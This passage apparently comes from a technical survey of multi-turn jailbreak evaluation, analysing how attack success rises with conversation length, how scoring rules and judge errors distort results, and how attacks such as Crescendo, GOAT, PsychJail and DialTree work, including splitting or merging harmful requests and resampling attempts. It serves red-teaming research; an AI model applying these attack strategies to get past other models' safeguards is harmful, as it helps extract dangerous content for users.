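The same study also varied the maximum number of turns from one to seven. On three targets, success rose up to five turns and then fell slightly at seven. Under any-turn scoring, a higher turn limit alone can't cause this fall. The attacker probably changed too, because the number of turns was also a setting in its training. Guo and colleagues suspect that a reward based only on the outcome gives an attacker too little guidance in long conversations. The fall could also be noise, since the success rate on five closed models had a standard deviation of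 3 to 11 points across five training runs with different random seeds.

### An attacker trained to succeed early

PsychJail provides the most complete cumulative results. Feng and colleagues trained a separate attacker against each of four targets and published the share of requests that had produced harm by turns 1, 2 and 3. The hazards can be calculated from these shares. The turn-5 column below combines their results for three sets of requests.

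| Target | Harm by turn 1 | By turn 2 | By turn 3 | By turn 5 | Hazard at turn 2 | Hazard at turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.2% | 78.3% | 79.7% | 80.3% | 33.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 64.3% | 79.9% | 81.2% | 81.6% | 43.8% | 6.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.5% | 90.4% | 92.6% | 93.2% | 67.5% | 23.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 63.2% | 91.0% | 93.6% | 94.1% | 75.5% | 28.6% |

The second turn raised measured harm by 11 to 28 points, the third by 1 to 3, and the fourth and fifth together by about half a point. The mean turn of success was between 1.20 and 1.37.

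This attacker had a strong reason to hurry. Its reward for success was the highest value, over all turns, of

s_t / t,

where s_t is the judge's harm score for the reply at turn t, from 0 to 1. A reply with the maximum score earned 1 at turn 1, 0.5 at turn 2 and only 0.2 at turn 5. A doubtful reply with a score of 0.6 at turn 1 was therefore worth more than an unmistakably harmful one at turn 2.

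The effect showed up in training, where the average turn of first success fell by roughly one to three turns, depending on the target, while the targets stayed frozen. Feng and colleagues also trained a version of the attacker against Qwen without dividing the reward by t. Its successes came later, and its average success rate was 90.4% instead of 93.0%. The steep start of the PsychJail curves therefore comes partly from the reward, and an attacker rewarded less for early success could have produced a slower rise on the same four models.

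The curves may also be too high, because the classifier that supplied the training reward also judged the final test, and the attacker may have learned to exploit its mistakes. Guo and colleagues reduced this risk by training with one judge and testing with another. Three of the paper's authors rated 132 exchanges, and their ratings agreed substantially with the test judge's.

### What a flat stretch means

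A curve may go flat because the target would never answer the remaining requests harmfully, because the attacker has run out of new approaches, or because the software has stopped giving the attacker useful chances. Other curves reach the end of the turn budget without going flat.

Yan and colleagues found that attack success levelled off between three and five turns on their five targets, so they set a limit of five turns. After each exchange, their program, MUSE, puts the original harmful question to the target, with the conversation so far as context, and judges the answer. A five-turn conversation therefore contains five of these checks in addition to the five ordinary replies. The levelling off means that further context of the kind MUSE generates did little to make the targets answer the original question. Success could follow a different curve for an attacker that never asks the question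 outright and collects the answer in pieces.

Changing the attacker is a good way to find out whether the requests that haven't yet led to a failure are safe. Guo and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 with an attacker trained only on 397 example conversations, then with the same attacker after reinforcement learning. The first version succeeded on 1.5% of requests and the second on 71%. A team with only the first version could have run longer conversations, seen almost no new failures, and concluded that Claude Sonnet 4 was safe on nearly every request.

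When DialTree made five separate attempts at each request instead of one, its success rate on Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 71% to 96.5%. Most of the requests that failed in one five-turn conversation therefore produced harm in another.

PsychJail's results also depended on which model the attacker was trained against. Feng and colleagues tested two attackers on Llama with the same HarmBench requests and turn budget. The attacker trained against Llama succeeded on 83.5% of the requests, compared with 48% for the one trained against Mistral.

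#### Four attacks on the same tasks

Novikova and colleagues plotted cumulative success for four attacks, using the same judge and a limit of 20 messages to the target per run. R³ and Crescendo could use up to ten turns and ten backtracks, while the other two attacks could use 20 turns. The success rates are ASR@5, so each task had five runs. They found that the three older attacks "often plateau early".

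They also published the area under each curve, which is equivalent to the curve's average height over the 20 messages. Dividing this average by the final height shows how early the successes came. The result is close to 100% if nearly all came with the first message, and about 50% if they were spread evenly. The table averages results over the six targets for a set of 15 tasks.

| Attack | Final success rate | Average height of the curve | Average as a share of final |
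|---|---|---|---|
| GOAT | 35.6% | 32.5% | 91% |
| Crescendo | 25.6% | 21.5% | 84% |
| R³ | 57.8% | 44.0% | 76% |
| ActorAttack | 17.8% | 6.0% | 34% |

GOAT made most of its gains in the first few messages. R³'s success rate on the same tasks was 22 percentage points higher, so GOAT's gains levelled off while some of the remaining tasks were still unsafe. R³ also kept finding new successes for longer.

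On these tasks, ActorAttack's successes came late instead of plateauing early, probably because it prepares a whole chain of questions in advance and begins with harmless ones. A test with a small budget would miss most of its successes. The figures are approximate, since each task is worth 6.7 points on a given target and the published areas have only two decimal places, but rounding can't account for the difference between 91% and 34%.

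#### When the software causes the plateau

An attack's own rules can also flatten its curve. R³ normally keeps an exchange only if the reply gets a higher risk score, on a scale from 0 to 100, than any exchange it has kept. Otherwise it deletes the exchange and tries again, up to ten times. If a conversation reaches a score of 90 without meeting the judge's definition of success, almost no later reply can beat that score, so the program uses its remaining retries deleting exchanges, some of which might have led to a success.

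Novikova and colleagues found this pattern in their logs. Of the conversations that reached the 80–100 band without success, 8.7% later succeeded, compared with 18.8% of those whose best score was between 40 and 60. The researchers suggest capping or resetting the score to beat, or rejecting an exchange only when its score is very low. If one of these changes worked, the curve would rise for longer even though the target had not changed.

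PsychJail may have a similar problem. Its attacker had to write each message in a strict format, and a malformed message ended the conversation. Five turns for each of 543 requests would give 2,715 attacker messages per target. Feng and colleagues counted 2,688 well-formed messages for Qwen and 2,563 for Mistral, but only 2,278 for Gemma and 2,134 for Llama. These counts appear to come from the same conversations as the success rates. If so, about 16% of the possible turns are missing for Gemma and 21% for Llama.

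These two targets also have the lowest curves. Many of the missing turns may have come after a success, where they would not affect the result. But some conversations may have ended early, before the attacker could succeed, and these are censored in the sense of the previous section. The low hazards for Llama and Gemma at turn 3 could therefore partly reflect the attacker's formatting errors.

### Do more resistant targets flatten later?

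A more resistant model's curve flattens at a later turn if the model has a lower hazard, but not if it is only vulnerable to fewer requests. The previous section's patchy model (a 40% hazard on 30% of requests) reaches 90% of its ceiling by turn 5. Halving the share of vulnerable requests to 15% halves the ceiling, but the curve still reaches 90% of it by turn 5. Halving the hazard to 20% instead leaves the ceiling at 30%, but the curve doesn't reach 90% of it until turn 11. A test with a budget of five turns would show a lower success rate in both cases, even though the model with the lower hazard would eventually fail on as many requests as the original.

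The published results show little sign that attacks take longer to succeed on more resistant models. In the PsychJail data, Llama and Gemma were the more resistant targets, but 84% of the successes on Llama and 79% of those on Gemma came at turn 1, compared with 76% on Qwen and 67% on Mistral. About 97% of the successes on each model had occurred by turn 2. It seems more likely that fewer requests could succeed on Llama and Gemma at all than that each vulnerable request had a lower chance of succeeding on each turn, although the missing turns make the comparison less certain.

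DialTree's results support the same conclusion. Guo and colleagues report that the attacker's average number of messages was between 2.0 and 3.2 for each of the ten targets. Grok 4 had both the lowest attack success rate, at 75%, and the lowest average number of messages.

In the MUSE tests, success levelled off in the same range of three to five turns, even though the final rates ran from 6% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 78.5% on Qwen2.5 7B. Yan and colleagues needed an average of 26 model calls for each success on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 5 to 12 on the other four targets. Because conversations were capped at five turns, the extra effort had to go into trying more conversations rather than longer ones. The cap also means that a model that begins to fail at turn 8 would look safe in all three of these studies.

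*Visual Exclusivity Attacks* (Zhang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models that accept images, including more recent ones such as GPT-5. The harmful requests depend on information in a picture, such as a technical diagram, that a text description can't fully replace. The paper's multi-turn attack succeeded on 65.0% of requests with the open model InternVL3-8B, 46.3% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 13.8% with GPT-5. On GPT-5, asking outright succeeded on 0.6% of requests and Crescendo on 3.1%, so the choice of multi-turn attack made a large difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was less resistant than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, on which the paper's attack succeeded 27.2% of the time.

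The number of turns has a different meaning in this attack. A planning model writes the strategy for the whole conversation before sending the first message, and the attack succeeds only if the target's final reply meets the harmful goal. The early turns set up a context and are not supposed to produce harm, so nearly all the measured risk falls on the last turn. If successful plans were longer for GPT-5 than for an open model, this would show what the planner had learned to write for each target. To find out when GPT-5 starts to fail, researchers would have to run the planner with several limits on plan length.

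## Do extra turns weaken the model, or only give the tester more chances?

A harm rate that rises with the turn budget has two possible explanations. Earlier turns may change how the target treats later ones, so that it answers a message at turn 5 that it would have refused at turn 1. Or earlier turns may make no difference, and each message is another attempt with the same chance of success as in a fresh conversation.

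Suppose a single message has a 10% chance of getting a harmful reply. If each turn is just another independent chance at the same rate, the probability of at least one harmful reply in five turns is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If the chance instead rises by five percentage points each turn, reaching 30% at turn 5, that probability is 68%. A team that ran five fresh single-turn attempts would measure 41% in both cases, understating the second by 27 points. Only longer conversations would reveal the difference. If extra turns only add chances, the tester can make up for a low turn budget with more attempts. Fresh attempts also use fewer tokens, because the harness doesn't have to resend a growing history.

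Earlier turns can also make a target harder to attack. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Turns Matter*, trained an attacker called TRACE for conversations of up to five turns. After a refusal in the first two turns, attacks could still recover on Qwen2.5 7B but rarely did on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Against a target like gpt-oss-20b, a tester gains more from starting a new conversation than from adding another turn.

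### A fair test

The fair test compares one conversation of T turns with T fresh single-turn attempts, so that the target answers the same number of messages either way. Both sides need the same attacker model, requests and judge, and any harmful reply should count as a success. The single-turn attempts also have to vary, because a target that always picks its most likely reply will answer the same message the same way every time.

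Comparing a full conversation with independent attempts doesn't show whose memory matters, because in a conversation both the attacker and the target remember the earlier turns. To separate the two effects, testers can add a third condition in which the attacker reads all the earlier replies but the target sees each message as the start of a new conversation. PAIR, the attack that rewrites its request after each round, works this way. If a full conversation does better than this third condition, the target's memory is the likely reason. If the third condition does better than independent attempts, the attacker has learned something from the replies.

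*MultiBreak* (2026) found that conversations exposed more failures than single prompts with the same harmful intents, but the comparison was loose. A separate system wrote the single prompts, and a six-turn conversation counted as one attempt, just as a single prompt did. The conversations' advantage could come from the context, the extra messages or better writing.

#### An upper limit for fresh attempts

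If nobody has run the fresh attempts, the success rate of a single attempt still gives an upper limit on what they could achieve. Let p_i be the chance that one attempt succeeds on request i, and let p be the average over all requests. With N independent attempts, the chance of at least one success on request i is 1 − (1 − p_i)^N. Each further increase in p_i adds less to this chance, so requests with high and low values of p_i average out to less than a set of equally difficult requests would give:

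average of [1 − (1 − p_i)^N] ≤ 1 − (1 − p)^N.

The two sides are equal if every request is equally difficult. Otherwise the gap can be large, as these invented cases show:

| Chance of success per attempt | Average | At least one success in five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 35% on every request | 35% | 88.4% |
| 20% on half the requests, 50% on the rest | 35% | 82.1% |
| 0% on half the requests, 70% on the rest | 35% | 49.9% |

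The gap also appears in real data. He and colleagues used an untrained attacker to make three attempts at each of 159 HarmBench requests. On gpt-oss-20b, 22.6% of attempts succeeded, and 42.1% of requests had at least one success, compared with the formula's limit of 53.7%. The share of requests with at least one success was 40.9% on Llama 3.1 8B (limit 54.5%) and 76.1% on Qwen2.5 7B (limit 83.2%). Each attempt was a conversation, but the formula applies to attempts of any kind.

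AutoAdv succeeded 35% of the time with one turn, which matches the average in the invented cases, so the last column shows what five fresh attempts might have achieved instead of five turns. Reddy and colleagues did not make this comparison. The limit of 88.4% is above the 86% that AutoAdv reached with five turns, so we can't tell from its results which explanation is right. If half the requests were impossible, as in the last row, fresh attempts would have reached only 50%, and the other 36 points would have to come from the target's memory or the attacker's learning.

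PsychJail reports a result above the limit, which is more informative. Its attacker succeeded against Mistral 7B 63.2% of the time by turn 1 and 91.0% by turn 2, while two fresh attempts at 63.2% would succeed at most 86.5% of the time. The turn-1 rate is a reasonable estimate of a fresh attempt's chance of success because the attacker was trained to succeed early. The conversation therefore seems to have helped at turn 2, though this may be because the attacker remembered the first turn rather than because the target did. On the other three targets, the turn-2 rate was below the limit.

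DialTree's 81.5% after five turns also exceeds its limit, which is 78.0% if p is the turn-1 rate of 26.1%. This is weaker evidence, because if the attacker uses its first message to set up later ones, the turn-1 rate understates what it could do with only one message.

### Conversations and single prompts with similar numbers of calls

He and colleagues also compared existing attacks. They limited conversations to five turns and adjusted the single-turn attacks to call the target roughly as many times as the multi-turn ones. The success rates below are averages over three sets of requests. AutoDAN-Turbo saves strategies and reuses them, Jailbreak-R1 is an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, and X-Teaming uses several AI models to plan and revise an attack.

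| Attack | Does the target see earlier turns? | Attacker model | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN-Turbo | No | Qwen2.5 7B | 71.2% | 47.5% | 3.9% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | No | Its own trained model | 43.2% | 30.9% | 3.3% |
| PAIR | No | Qwen2.5 7B | 29.8% | 26.4% | 4.2% |
| Crescendo | Yes | GPT-4o | 55.8% | 21.7% | 8.5% |
| MUSE | Yes | GPT-4o | 44.5% | 15.6% | 5.1% |
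| X-Teaming | Yes | GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 32B | 44.5% | 35.6% | 35.1% |
| ActorAttack | Yes | GPT-4o | 37.3% | 37.0% | 35.4% |
| Untrained attacker | Yes | Qwen2.5 3B | 43.0% | 23.2% | 20.8% |

On Qwen and Llama, the single-turn attack AutoDAN-Turbo beat every conversation attack in the table, even though most of the conversation attacks used a much stronger attacker model. A tester with only these two targets would have little reason to run conversations. On gpt-oss-20b, every single-turn attack averaged below 5%, while X-Teaming and ActorAttack both reached about 35%. They still led by a wide margin when He and colleagues used two other judges. But conversation alone was not enough, since Crescendo and MUSE, which are also conversation attacks, stayed below 9%.

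PAIR and the untrained attacker are the most closely matched methods in the table. Both could send about five messages and used small models from the same family. Success rates were higher when the target could see the earlier turns on gpt-oss-20b (20.8% against 4.2%) and Qwen (43.0% against 29.8%), but slightly lower on Llama. The attackers' instructions and stopping rules may also have differed, so the target's memory is only one possible cause of these differences.

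*David vs. Goliath* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an attacker to make another AI agent misuse its tools, in one version with a single turn and another with up to three. On the hardest tasks, the attacker's peak success rate during training was 73.1% with a single turn and 77.4% with up to three. The single-turn attacker had a larger token budget but still learned to write short messages of about 70 tokens. In this setting, extra turns gave the attacker little advantage, whether by weakening the model or by allowing more attempts, although the result might be different for an attack that depends on slow preparation.

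Yang, Lee and colleagues argued more generally in *Multi-turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* (2025) that extra turns work like repeated attempts. According to He and colleagues' summary, they argued that when an attacker keeps making the request directly, using several turns often helps about as much as resampling single-turn attempts.

### The same content in one message or several

Another approach keeps the content fixed and changes only its form. In *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024) disguised harmful requests with a word code and sent each one both as a single message and as several shorter messages. They labelled 382 cases by hand, across eight models from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3 Opus. The single message succeeded 21.0% of the time and the split version 24.1%. They appear to have labelled only the last reply in each form, so the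 split version would have had no extra chances to succeed.

The average difference is small, but results vary more between models. Of the attacks that worked on Claude 3 Opus in at least one form, 41.7% worked only when split and 8.3% only as a single message. Of the successful attacks on GPT-3.5, none worked only when split and 33.3% worked only as a single message. Gibbs and colleagues concluded that defending against one form does not guarantee protection against the other.

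Chance could account for much of this mismatch. If each attack has a 50% chance of success in either form, two-thirds of the attacks that succeed at least once will succeed in only one form. Running each form twice would have shown how often the same form gives different results. The percentages for Claude 3 Opus are multiples of one-twelfth, so they may come from as few as 12 attacks. With 12 attacks, five would have worked only when split and one only as a single message.

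Six models understood the split messages less often than the single ones. Llama 3 8B, for example, understood 67.4% of the single messages but only 47.8% of the split ones. A model can't help with a request it doesn't understand, so splitting may have weakened the models' refusals by more than the 3.1-point difference suggests.

In *One-Shot is Enough*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) took successful conversations by the human testers in Li and colleagues' study and merged the tester's messages from each one into a single prompt. The merged prompts succeeded in 70.6% to 95.9% of cases across four models. On GPT-4o, their success rate was as much as 17.5 percentage points higher than that of the original conversations.

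The comparison favored the merged prompts in two ways. Ha and colleagues made three versions of each prompt and used the most harmful result, but ran each conversation only once. If three independent versions each succeed 40% of the time, at least one will succeed 78% of the time. The conversations were also less effective when replayed, because the testers had written their later messages in response to a different model.

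The study still shows that a target doesn't always need to receive the content in stages. But an attacker may still need a conversation. The human testers had already found content that worked, and they may have needed the replies to find it.

### Taking turns out of a successful conversation

To find out which earlier turns a successful attack depended on, He and colleagues removed them one at a time. They replaced one earlier exchange with a note that a round of dialogue was missing, kept the attacker's last message unchanged, and had the target answer it again. If the new answer was harmless, they counted the missing turn as critical to the attack.

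By this measure, 47.1% of the earlier turns in successful conversations were critical and 52.9% were redundant. Hardly any would be critical if each turn only gave the tester another chance, because the last message would then work equally well without the others. In failed conversations, removing a turn made the last reply harmful in only 5.9% of cases, so removal seems unlikely to change the outcome just at random.

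This is the most direct evidence that context matters, but it has two important limits. First, if either of two early turns is enough to prepare the target, removing only one changes nothing, so both count as redundant even though removing both would make the attack fail. He and colleagues therefore describe the method as an approximation. Second, the last message may refer to something in the missing turn. In the library test from the first section, the chatbot can't answer "What does he do in the last chapter?" without knowing who "he" is. A harmless answer would then show that the request had become unclear, not that the chatbot had become cautious again.

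The attacker's messages were also more often unsafe later in the conversation. In successful attacks on Qwen2.5 7B, a classifier rated 14% of first messages and 80% of fifth messages as unsafe. On gpt-oss-20b, the share rose from 2% to 46%. The early turns in these attacks were mostly preparation, so it would be wrong to count the five turns as five equal attempts, regardless of what the target remembered.

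In a related approach, *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (2026) keeps the attacker's messages unchanged and measures how much of the earlier history the target still needs once the later messages have been written. That last condition matters because the attacker may have needed a reply to write its next message even if the target no longer needs to see that reply.

### Should each turn count as an attempt?

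Repeated sampling matters between conversations as well as within them. Zhang and colleagues tested whether each new attempt needs a new strategy. They ran Crescendo's message generator repeatedly with one fixed strategy, so that only the wording varied randomly between runs, and compared it with X-Teaming's generator, which followed a different strategy in each run. Both used the same rules for retries and stopping.

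Crescendo reached a high success rate within the first few runs and X-Teaming climbed more gradually, but they ended at comparable levels. A second conversation with the same plan can therefore find new failures, and a test with one conversation per request can miss many, as DialTree's repeated attempts on Claude Sonnet 4 also showed. Each Crescendo or X-Teaming run was a whole conversation, so the experiment doesn't compare five turns with five fresh messages.

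If attempts matter this much, a fair comparison between attacks has to count them consistently. In *SEMA-Auto*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) present an attacker that decides when to stop. They argue that judging only the final reply makes a conversation count as one attempt, like a single-turn attack. Counting success at any turn makes every reply another chance, so they treat it, alongside ASR@N, as a way to scale up an attack.

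Feng, Liu and colleagues combine turns and attempts in a measure called ASR≤T@N, the share of requests for which any of the first T replies in any of N attempts is harmful. One conversation with T = 10 gives the judge up to ten replies to score, and so do ten attempts with only the final reply scored. They keep T and N separate because turns in the same conversation are not independent. They also point out that any-turn scoring favours attackers that take more turns. Their earlier attacker, SEMA, always takes seven turns, so it has seven chances, while SEMA-Auto stopped after an average of 3.7 turns on HarmBench. Their results for ten turns and for ten attempts come from different targets, so they don't show whether extra turns or extra attempts help the attacker more.

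A real attacker also gets these extra chances. Someone who sends ten messages needs only one harmful answer, at any turn, so any-turn scoring makes sense for estimating how much harm a ten-turn conversation could produce. But it doesn't show that the conversation weakened the target. The same person could have sent ten messages in ten new chats, so testing that claim requires a comparison with fresh attempts.

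Extra replies also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one reply in 18% of harmless ten-turn conversations. Comparing ten-turn conversations with single-turn ones would count these errors as an effect of conversation length. Comparing each ten-turn conversation with ten fresh single-turn attempts would give the judge the same number of chances to be wrong on both sides.

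## How does the scoring rule alter the effect of extra turns?

Most of the calculations so far assume any-turn scoring, but some studies score only the final reply, and in others a judge reads the whole transcript and gives it a single mark. The choice of rule can change a published rate by more than 60 percentage points, and it can determine whether longer conversations look riskier or safer than single messages.

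### One conversation, three verdicts

Suppose the library chatbot from the first section describes the novel's setting at turn 1, reveals the murderer's name at turn 2, and refuses to discuss the ending at turns 3 and 4. Any-turn scoring counts the conversation as a failure because of turn 2, while final-turn scoring counts it as safe because the last reply is a refusal. A judge of the whole transcript might give it a middle score. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a test of models that read images as well as text, includes a scale from 1 to 5 on which a conversation gets a 3 if the model's safety stance is inconsistent across turns. Whether a 3 counts as a failure depends on the cut-off.

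A judge that reads the whole transcript can also catch harm spread over several replies. If the chatbot mentions at turn 1 that the murderer is left-handed, and at turn 2 that the cook is the only left-handed suspect, neither reply alone identifies the murderer, so a judge that sees one reply at a time would pass both.

A single mark per conversation doesn't show when the failure happened. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), which tests how models respond to people in a suicidal crisis, includes 20 adversarial conversations of about 40 exchanges each. Reviewers found at least one violation in 18 of them, but they labelled only whole conversations, so the labels can't show how many would have failed within ten turns.

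Averaging the marks of individual replies has a different problem, because harmless replies can offset a harmful one. Hu and colleagues used averages alongside their survival curves, with a pass mark of 2.8 for safety. On a scale from −3 to 3, one reply at −3 among otherwise perfect ones gives an average of 0 over two turns and 2.4 over ten. Both fail at 2.8, but with a pass mark of 2, the ten-turn conversation would pass.

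### Why only the final-turn rate can fall

Extending a conversation can't lower the any-turn rate, because a later reply can't undo an earlier harmful one. The final-turn rate can go either way, because a target may return to refusing. From turn B to turn B + 1, it changes by

(share of conversations that go from harmless to harmful) − (share that go from harmful to harmless).

In *TAF-MED*, Jamil and Schmitt (2026) ran 500 three-turn scripts on eight models. In each script, a user describes a serious illness, announces a plan to treat it without a doctor and asks for guidance on medication, then asks two follow-up questions in pursuit of the same plan. GPT-4o labelled a reply unsafe if it made the plan easier to carry out, for example by recommending a drug or a dose. The user's messages did not depend on the model's replies, so the first two turns also work as a two-turn test.

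| Model | One turn | Two turns, final reply unsafe | Three turns, final reply unsafe | Three turns, any reply unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 14.8% | 25.8% | 12.0% | 35.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.2% | 40.4% | 21.4% | 49.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.8% | 91.2% | 86.4% | 97.2% |
| All eight models | 26.4% | 63.0% | 53.1% | 71.6% |

Across all eight models, the third turn lowered the final-turn rate by 9.9 percentage points but raised the any-turn rate by about 6 points, based on the published counts. For Grok 4.3, the three-turn rate was slightly below the single-message rate under final-turn scoring, but more than twice the single-message rate under any-turn scoring.

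Of the 2,521 conversations with an unsafe reply at turn 2, 495 had a safe one at turn 3. Some of these changes could be due to a different mix of questions at turn 3 rather than to the models becoming more careful. The follow-ups came from seven types of question, and among conversations that began safely, the share of unsafe replies at turn 2 ranged from 21.5% to 79.9% depending on the type.

### The same attacks under both rules

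Feng, Liu and colleagues compared the two rules by running each attack once on 159 HarmBench requests and judging the replies with the HarmBench classifier.

| Attack | When a conversation stops | GPT-4o, final turn | GPT-4o, any of first ten | Llama 3.1 8B, final turn | Llama 3.1 8B, any of first ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOAT | After ten turns | 17.6% | 64.2% | 5.0% | 66.7% |
| SEMA | After seven turns | 62.9% | 78.0% | 73.0% | 92.5% |
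| Crescendo | When its own judge reports success, or after ten turns | 43.4% | 49.1% | 48.4% | 56.6% |
| SEMA-Auto | When the attacker decides, or after ten turns | 80.5% | 87.4% | 77.4% | 88.1% |

GOAT has the largest gaps between any-turn and final-turn scoring because it continues for all ten turns whatever the target replies. On Llama, it got a harmful reply at some turn for 106 requests, but only 8 conversations ended with one. Crescendo stops when its own judge marks the attack as successful, so the harmful reply is usually the last one. On GPT-4o, Crescendo scores 26 points higher than GOAT under final-turn scoring but 15 points lower under any-turn scoring.

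Extra turns can also make an attacker lose a success it already had. Averaged over five targets, SEMA had elicited a harmful reply for 75.3% of requests by turn 3 and 83.8% by turn 7, but only 67.4% of its conversations ended with a harmful reply. The full seven-turn attack therefore scored lower when only the final reply counted than its first three turns did when a harmful reply at any turn counted.

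For the Jigsaw Puzzle attack, which spreads one request over many short messages, the any-turn success rate was sometimes lower than the final-reply rate. On GPT-4.1 mini, the attack succeeded 61.6% of the time when only the final reply was scored, but 28.9% when success in any of the first ten turns counted. According to the paper's appendix, Jigsaw Puzzle's conversations averaged 10.9 turns and the any-turn count stops at turn 10, so it probably missed many of the final replies. If both figures come from the same conversations, at least 52 of the 159 requests succeeded only after turn 10. Counting every turn would have given an any-turn rate of at least 61.6%.

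#### Which rule fits the purpose?

Besides the equal-attempts argument from the previous section, Feng, Liu and colleagues defend final-turn scoring by arguing that a good attacker should know when it has succeeded, and that one that continues and loses its success was only lucky. Final-turn scoring is a reasonable way to compare attackers, but it understates the danger to the public because the attacker still has the harmful answer if the model later refuses. The researchers accept this point, so they report any-turn results separately.

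The case for scoring only the final turn is stronger when a test looks for help rather than harm. Rein and colleagues check whether a model gives a person in crisis the support that clinicians specified, and they score only the last reply. When they instead gave credit for support in any reply, agreement with clinicians fell from 0.810 to 0.612 on kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. However, the clinicians appear to have labelled only final replies, which would favour final-turn scoring.

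Help offered early in a conversation can still be useful later, because a phone number given in turn 1 is still on the screen at turn 3. Rein and colleagues looked at conversations in which a model recognised the crisis but left out a specified step, such as naming a crisis service. The final reply offered no route to human help in 18% of these conversations, but the model offered none at any point in only 5.5%.

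### How judge errors add up

The build-up of false alarms mentioned in the previous section follows a simple formula. If a judge wrongly flags a share f of harmless replies, and its errors are independent, any-turn scoring will count this share of harmless conversations as harmful by turn B:

1 − (1 − f)^B.

If a judge has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless reply and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one reply in 9.6% of harmless 10-turn conversations and 26.0% of 30-turn ones. Real errors are often related, since a target's style that causes one false alarm may cause another. In the extreme case, the judge flags every reply in 1% of harmless conversations and none in the rest, so the share of conversations flagged stays at 1% regardless of length.

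False alarms can make the measured harm rate rise with extra turns even when the true rate stays flat. The invented first-turn model from earlier fails on 20% of requests at turn 1 and never fails later. If the judge catches every real failure but also has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm on each turn, the measured harm rate would be 20.8% at one turn, 27.6% at ten and 40.8% at thirty.

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula that can undo this kind of error if the judge's error rates are known. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

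(share of real successes the judge catches) × α + (share of failures it wrongly flags) × (1 − α).

The correction formula was stated for single replies. Applying it to conversations requires the judge's error rates for whole conversations at the turn budget being tested. In the ten-turn example, the judge wrongly flags 9.6% of safe conversations, so the corrected rate is α = (0.276 − 0.096) / (1 − 0.096), or about 20%. Using the single-reply rate of 1% instead would give almost 27%.

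#### How often judges are wrong

Jamil and Schmitt did check whole conversations. Two physicians labelled 400 of them and found unsafe guidance in 282, while GPT-4o found it in 264. The reported agreement implies that GPT-4o missed 22 unsafe conversations and wrongly flagged 4 of the 118 safe ones. If errors were independent across the three turns, that false-alarm rate corresponds to about 1.1% per reply, close to the rate in the example above. Because GPT-4o had more misses than false alarms, its any-turn rate in this sample was 4.5 percentage points below the physicians' rate.

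Other judges have done much worse. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, a test of single-turn attacks, report that their automated judge flagged 37.9% of safe replies and missed 16.4% of hazardous ones. If false alarms occurred at that rate independently on each turn, a judge would flag at least one reply in 99% of harmless ten-turn conversations. The 37.9% rate probably doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because the overall rate of unsafe replies under attack was 18.65%, less than half of what false alarms alone would have produced.

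The same problem affects attacks that make many separate attempts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four AI judges with human labels and found that they did little better than chance on a balanced set of harmful and harmless replies. The set was unusually hard because another judge had already flagged every reply in it. In one comparison, an attack that can try up to 10,000 variations of a request had the highest reported success rate, but it had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged replies that were really harmful.

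One recommendation is to collect several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first. If half of all flagged replies are actually harmful and the errors are independent, one flagged reply gives 50% confidence that the target failed, and three give 87.5%. A harness could apply the same advice by continuing a conversation after the first flag.

False alarms probably don't explain all of GOAT's 66.7% on Llama. The judge flagged only 5.0% of the final replies there, so a constant false-alarm rate is unlikely to be much higher than 5%. At that rate, ten independent judgments would flag 40% of conversations. The gap between 40% and 66.7% suggests that Llama gave harmful replies more often in the middle of these conversations than at the end.

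### Judges that decide when to stop

A judge's errors have a further effect if the harness ends the conversation as soon as the judge reports success. Feng, Liu and colleagues took conversations that the judges inside Crescendo and X-Teaming had ended this way and reran the same judge on the same reply, with the same instructions and settings.

| Attack | Score needed to stop | Second call also met the threshold |
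|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 80 out of 100 | 82.8% |
| X-Teaming | 5 out of 5 | 92.0% |

When Crescendo's judge changed its verdict, the new score was 0 in 71.0% of cases, so most of the reversals were not borderline. The researchers repeated only the calls that had reported success, so the test doesn't show how many rejected replies would have passed on a second call. But the harness gives rejected conversations another turn and ends accepted ones, so a single mistaken acceptance decides the result.

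Requiring the judge to accept a reply twice before flagging it would guard against random errors with little extra computation. If the judge has a 1% chance of accepting a harmless reply on each independent call, it has a 0.01% chance of accepting it twice, and only 0.3% of harmless 30-turn conversations would be flagged. A second call wouldn't help with mistakes that the judge makes every time.

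Using a different judge for the final score exposes some of those mistakes, but it also means that the judge that stops the conversation is not the one that scores it. The HarmBench classifier decided when to stop for TRACE and for TROJail, another attacker trained by reinforcement learning. A second AI judge accepted only 61.6% of the successes the classifier had declared for TRACE and 51.6% of those for TROJail. Some of the rejected conversations might have satisfied the second judge if they had continued for another turn.

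### Three refusal rates

A refusal rate also depends on which replies count. In the library conversation at the start of this section, the chatbot refused at turns 3 and 4. Its refusal rate is therefore 0% at the first turn, 50% across all replies, and 100% if a single refusal makes the whole conversation count as refused. The chatbot also named the murderer, but none of these rates reflects that.

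Like the any-turn harm rate, the any-turn refusal rate rises with the turn budget because each extra turn adds another chance for the model to refuse. If a model has a 20% chance of refusing each message, independent of the others, it will refuse at least once in 67% of five-turn conversations and 89% of ten-turn ones. A longer test can therefore produce higher any-turn rates of both refusal and harm for the same model.

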